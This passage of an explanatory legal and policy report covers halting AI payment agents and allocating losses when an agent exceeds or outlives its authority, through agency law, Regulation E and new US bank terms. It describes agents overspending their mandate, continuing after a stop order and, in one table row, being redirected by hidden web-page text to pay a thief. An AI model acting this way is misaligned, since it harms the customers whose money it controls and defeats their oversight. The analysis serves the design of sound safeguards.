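These entries describe particular versions, so a company should test the one it runs. It should also be wary of definitions of shutdown that cover only the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that a California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined "full shutdown" as stopping a model, its training and the versions its developer controls. A payment agent could be fully shut down under that definition while thousands of pounds in payments were still in the bank's queue.

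*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through controls that the agent cannot tamper with. These controls should range from slowing the agent down to ending it, and whoever runs the agent's environment should be responsible for reversing the effects of the agent's actions.

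For the payment agent, a useful drill starts with test payments at every stage. Someone on the night shift, from the list of people allowed to use the stop, then uses it without help. Calling an engineer who happens to know the system would hide the problem the drill is supposed to find. An observer records the times to detect, decide and halt, which can replace the guesses in the exposure formula, and follows each payment:

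| Stage when the stop arrives | What should happen | Before restart |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is preparing the payment | The software discards it | The agent starts again from current facts |
| The payment is on hold | It stays there, even when the hold expires | A person approves it again or cancels it |
| The bank has it but has not replied | The company asks the bank for the outcome | Nobody sends it again until the outcome is known |
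| The bank has paid | Staff begin recovery if it was wrong | The amount counts towards the daily limit |

The observer also needs to check any agents to which the first one passed work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" that would invalidate every credential derived from the withdrawn grant, including those of sub-agents, without the sub-agents' cooperation. It would also settle the legal position of actions taken before and after the withdrawal. The kill switch still depends on the bank's software checking those credentials, so the drill should include a payment attempt with a cancelled credential.

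Restarting the agent needs a new decision by a named person, preferably someone other than the engineer who repaired the fault. That person should see what caused the stop, what has changed, and how the agent's records compare with the bank's. They should then issue a new grant, because switching the old one back on could revive approvals that staff meant to cancel. The new grant might have a £1,000 daily limit for the first week.

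## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds or outlives its grant

If a company stops its agent too late and fails to recover the money, somebody has to bear the loss. Courts have long dealt with human agents who exceed their instructions or carry on after losing their authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the American rules. Courts often follow it, but it is not legislation, so an institution still has to check the relevant state's law.

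### When a human agent's authority ends

Suppose a clerk, instead of software, handles the retailer's refunds. The clerk has *actual authority* to promise a refund if, at the time, the clerk reasonably believes from what the retailer has said or done that the retailer wants the clerk to do so. *Apparent authority* requires the customer to reasonably believe that the clerk has authority because of something the retailer did, such as putting the clerk behind the refunds desk. The clerk's own assurance is not enough.

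The finance manager ends all refunds at noon, but the news does not reach the clerk until 12:10:

| Time | What the clerk does | Is the retailer bound? |
|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | Promises a customer £60 | Yes. A revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, so the clerk still has actual authority |
| 12:15 | Promises another customer £80, knowing that refunds have ended | Yes, if the customer reasonably believes the clerk still handles refunds. The authority is now only apparent |
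| 12:20 | Promises £50 to a customer who has read a sign saying refunds have ended | No, unless the retailer later accepts the promise |

At 12:05 the manager considers the grant over, but the clerk's promise is still fully authorised in law. At 12:15 the retailer must pay the customer, though it can claim the money from the clerk. The retailer chose the clerk and could have put up the sign at noon, while the customer could not have known about the manager's decision.

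At common law, a principal's death traditionally ended an agent's authority at once, even if nobody knew of it. Under the Restatement, actual authority continues until the agent has notice of the death. If the principal loses capacity, actual authority continues until the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared the principal incapacitated. A third party without notice of the death or incapacity may be able to rely on apparent authority for longer. A durable power of attorney, however, survives the principal's incapacity.

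A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The act then counts as authorised from the start. The principal must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction before the outsider withdraws or events make it unfair to hold the outsider to the deal. Ratification does not have to be deliberate. A company that discovers its agent has bought the wrong printer, and uses it anyway, has probably ratified the purchase.

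### Why software fits these rules only by analogy

In law an agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act for another. Software cannot agree to anything, owe a duty or pay damages. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. On that view, a retailer could not avoid a promise its refund software made at 12:05 by arguing that the software lost permission at noon.

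The doctrines are still useful for comparison, but two of their tests are hard to apply. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent finds it out of stock, buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery, all within its spending limit. If an office assistant had done this, a court could look at common practice to judge whether the assistant's reading of the instruction was reasonable. An inference from a ranking formula is harder to judge, and harder to trace to anything the user said.

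Apparent authority depends on what the principal conveyed to the outsider. But the toner seller may see only an order from an agent that a shopping platform recognises, so the seller's confidence in the order comes from the platform rather than the user.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, uses neither test. It is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. Under it, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose.

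Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the Model Law also bars one party from relying on an action by the other's system if the other could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew this or could reasonably be expected to have known it. If a ten-person office's agent orders 5,000 desks, the supplier should therefore check with the office before shipping, but an order for one expensive desk would give it no reason to check. The defence of mistake in Quoine also depended on what the other side knew. The Model Law covers only the two parties to the contract, so it does not determine whether the office can recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent.

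The best-known ruling on an organisation's responsibility for its own software is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused the claim and argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

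The decision came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and does not bind other courts. It concerned wrong information, not an unauthorised payment. The airline gave no evidence of how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been an AI agent. The ruling supports holding a company responsible for what its website tells customers, but applying it to an agent that spends a customer's money is an inference.

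### What four American banks changed in autumn 2026

In October 2026 several large American banks began to respond to AI agents that log in with a customer's password. A legal summary in the National Law Review (2026) suggests that Meta's launch of Muse, a personal AI assistant, prompted the response several weeks later. The summary says four banks blocked such agents outright, but its table shows three. Wells Fargo allowed outside agents and put the risk on the customer.

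| Bank | Does it block outside agents? | Does it hold the customer to what they do? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes | Yes, if the customer lets one in despite the ban | Ban stated on 13 October. Reports date the new terms to 27 October 2026 or 1 January 2027 |
| Charles Schwab | Yes | Its October statements included no such term | Block stated on 16 October |
| Citigroup | Yes | Yes | Ban stated on 16 October, terms updated in November |
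| Wells Fargo | Not generally, but it may block particular tools | Yes | 24 November |

Sources disagree about when JPMorgan's agreement took effect, which could matter to anyone with a claim from November or December. The National Law Review gives 1 January 2027, but Durva More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives 27 October, as does Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report. A customer should check which version was in force on the day of the payment. The bank's earlier text, JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) of 18 March, already presumed that the bank's records of a customer's instructions were accurate.

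JPMorgan bans outside agents but also treats their instructions as the customer's own. It needs the second rule for agents that get past the ban, because an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks just like the customer. Such an agent has all the customer's powers, with no limit of its own, and leaves no separate record of what it did.

Citigroup's position is similar. Citi's (2026) notice on its user agreement announces a new section on the customer's responsibility for third-party agents. According to Realtid, which relies on TechCrunch, customers must bear the loss even if the tool leaks their password or is hacked. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* notes that customers take on no such liability by using Citi's own AI tools.

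Wells Fargo's summary of its new terms, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), warns that requests sent through an outside tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to Realtid's account of the full terms, the customer also answers for acts beyond the agent's mandate, and the bank need not check what the mandate was. The customer reportedly must withdraw the agent's authority in time and keep proof of doing so, and remains liable until the bank has been told of the withdrawal.

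Much of this extends a rule Wells Fargo already applied to people. Its *Online Access Agreement* (2026, version of 21 May) treats everything a customer's delegate does as authorised, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", until the customer tells the bank that the delegate's authority has ended and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. If the customer dies or loses capacity, the bank waits for written notice from a reliable source, such as a court. Human delegates log in with a separate username, and the bank offers tools to limit what some of them can do. When an agent uses the customer's own password, the same liability rule applies without those limits.

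Realtid, citing American Banker, reports that Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to link a customer's liability to proof that the customer revoked an agent's authority. A spokesperson explained that customers can grant and withdraw this authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it. That is a fair reason to require notice but a weaker reason to require proof, since a bank that has received notice can cut off the agent's access itself. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised a harder case, in which the agent carries on after receiving an order to stop and the customer can prove that it received the order.

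There is little public evidence of actual losses. Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week the firm blocks unauthorised agents trying to move clients' money. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* repeats an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some agents attempted actions their users had apparently not requested. Banks also have a commercial motive to block agents. An agent could move a household's cash from a current account paying 0.1 per cent to an alternative paying 3.3 per cent or more, and one estimate puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. That motive is a reason to doubt that a complete block on payments is the only safe answer, though it doesn't make the security concerns false.

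### What Regulation E protects

Federal law limits what these agreements can achieve. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if:

- someone other than the consumer initiated it;
- that person had no actual authority to do so;
- the consumer received no benefit from it.

A consumer who promptly reports a stolen card or password usually loses no more than $50 to unauthorised transfers, but a late report can cost much more. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. A consumer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a card, does not increase their liability.

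The Act forbids contracts from waiving these rights. If a thief guesses a customer's password, a term declaring every transfer authorised would not make the customer pay. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) makes the same general point about the banks' warnings.

The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, if a relative or colleague exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until the bank has been notified.

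This exception could cover a transfer made by an AI agent with a valid password, either because the software is only a tool and the consumer therefore initiated the transfer, or because the company behind the agent initiated it and the consumer had given that company the password. Neither reading helps the consumer, who can reply that regulators wrote the commentary for relatives and colleagues, not for a product whose behaviour the user can't predict. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that lawyers expect such transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

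The banks' new terms may change little when an agent exceeds its instructions, because Regulation E probably left that loss with the customer already. Those terms are more open to challenge in two other situations. The first is hacking. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery, so a bank could struggle to charge a customer for a thief's transfer on the ground that the password leaked from an AI company. The second is when a customer has told the bank to stop accepting an agent's transfers but has kept no proof of telling the agent, because what matters under Regulation E is notice to the bank.

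The protection covers only consumers. For a company's wire transfers and similar payments, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted, generally binds the company to an order that passed an agreed and commercially reasonable security check, even if nobody authorised it. The company can avoid liability for the order if it proves that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with such payments nor from someone who got access through a source it controlled. A company that gave its agent the credentials would find that hard to prove.

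### A $200 permission and a $2,000 payment

Suppose a customer gives an outside agent her banking password and tells it to buy a desk for no more than $200. At 14:00 the agent pays a shop $2,000 for one. She sees the payment at 14:40, withdraws her permission in the agent's app, and reaches the bank at 15:00.

The bank should first check whether the money has gone, because it may still be able to cancel a pending payment. If the money has gone, her refund claim will probably fail, because the agent had her password at 14:00 and the bank did not hear from her until an hour later. She can still require the bank to investigate, which it must normally do within 10 business days, or 45 calendar days if it credits her account in the meantime. If the agent sends another $2,000 at 15:30, her position is much better because she had already notified the bank. Wells Fargo's rule for delegates would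 give the bank a reasonable time to act, but any contrary law or regulation overrides that rule.

Telling the bank that "the agent" has lost permission may not be enough, because the bank cannot distinguish the agent's login from the customer's. The National Law Review advises banks to record the name of the agent and its provider, and to be able to change passwords and reset registered devices on request. The customer should ask the bank to do both during the call.

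Her claim against the agent's provider fits what went wrong much better. A human agent who spent ten times the permitted sum would have to compensate the principal for the loss, but software cannot be held liable, so she would have to rely on her contract with the provider, on negligence or on consumer law. The provider's terms may exclude liability for mistakes or cap it at a month's subscription. If the provider promised on its website that the agent could never exceed a spending limit, she could argue misrepresentation, and Moffatt would offer some support. Either way, she needs evidence of the $200 instruction, which may exist only in the provider's logs. A signed payment mandate or a reliable record of the transaction would settle that point.

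The shop has the best defence. It received an ordinary order at its advertised price and had no reason to suspect a $200 limit, so it could rely on the order under the Model Law's rule on surprises. Some retailers also cover this in their terms, and Target's now classify purchases through AI agents as authorised by the customer. The customer's most useful remedy may be to return the desk under the shop's returns policy. If she keeps it after learning what happened, she has probably accepted the purchase.

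Small changes to the facts can move the loss:

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| She told the bank at 13:00 | The bank should refund the $2,000, as long as she does not keep the desk |
| She withdrew permission in the app at 13:00 but did not tell the bank | The bank probably owes nothing. The provider has little excuse, because it had been told |
| The agent was paying a plumber's $200 bill | The plumber must normally return the extra $1,800, but may have a defence after spending it in good faith |
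| Hidden text on a web page made the agent pay a thief | The thief owes the money but has probably vanished. The claim against the bank is arguable and untested |
| She gave the agent a credit card number | Different rules apply, and they ask whether the user had actual, implied or apparent authority |

The last two rows matter most in practice. In FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, warns that hidden instructions of this kind could let a fraudster empty an account. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that shoppers' grounds for disputing an agent's purchase depend on whether they paid by credit or debit card.

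### The case for placing the loss on each party

The customer chose the agent, gave it the password and is the only person who knew from the start what she wanted. If others always paid for an agent's excesses, users would have little reason to choose carefully, and some would invent a limit after regretting a purchase. But a customer can't inspect how an agent interprets her words. Realtid reports that the marketing academic Kacy Kim told Wired, "Consumers approve goals, not every click". It is fair for the customer to bear the cost of a vague instruction, but less fair when the agent exceeds a clear limit of $200.

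The bank can spread losses across millions of accounts, and it already monitors payments for fraud. Making it pay would push it to build safer connections. Its best argument against paying is that it could not have known about the limit at 14:00. Making it refund such payments would also give it another reason to block all agents, including those that work well. Once the customer has given notice, however, the bank can stop the agent more easily than she can, and Regulation E rightly shifts the loss to the bank at that point.

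Only the provider had both the $200 limit and the details of the $2,000 payment before the money moved, and it could have compared them with one line of ordinary code. A New York enforcement attorney argued on the panel that PYMNTS covered that AI providers should bear such losses, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI creators should be liable for what they build. The main objection is that a small provider may be unable to pay if one fault affects thousands of customers at once, so liability would need to be backed by insurance. People could also disagree over whether the provider is the firm that sells the agent or the firm that trained the model. The firm that sells the agent should normally be liable first, since it accepts the customer's limit and connects the model to her account.

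The payee holds the money, and returning it is often the cheapest remedy. A merchant may also be the first to notice an absurd order. But if every automated purchase could be reversed because of an instruction the merchant never saw, merchants would refuse agents or charge more to serve them. FBT Gibbons notes that a merchant's usual evidence in a dispute (a genuine login, a valid payment and proof of delivery) does not refute a claim that the agent exceeded its authority. The payee should therefore have to return only money it has not earned or payments it had good reason to question.

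When an agent clearly breaches a recorded limit, the provider has the weakest case of any party for avoiding the loss, even though it may be the hardest to sue under current contracts. Federal policy does not settle who bears the loss. When a senator asked the Treasury nominee Rebekah Jurata who should pay for a rogue agent's transfer, she called the question timely and declined to take a position.

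Changing how agents get access would reduce the number of disputes over who bears the loss. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares three arrangements in an economic model. If platforms can exclude any agent, users and providers invest too little in useful automation. If users can admit any agent, providers invest too little in safety because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu prefer a third rule, which protects access for agents that meet verifiable standards, including revocability and an audit trail, and lets platforms refuse the rest. Their simulations are illustrative and do not estimate real losses.

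Banks already offer outside services limited connections for reading account data, and the National Law Review suggests they consider offering agents similar connections, with permissions and limits set for each agent. The federal rule on sharing such data is still being reconsidered, including whether banks may charge for access. With such a connection for payments, the customer could have registered the $200 limit with the bank, which would have refused the $2,000 payment at 14:00 and known which agent to cut off at 15:00.
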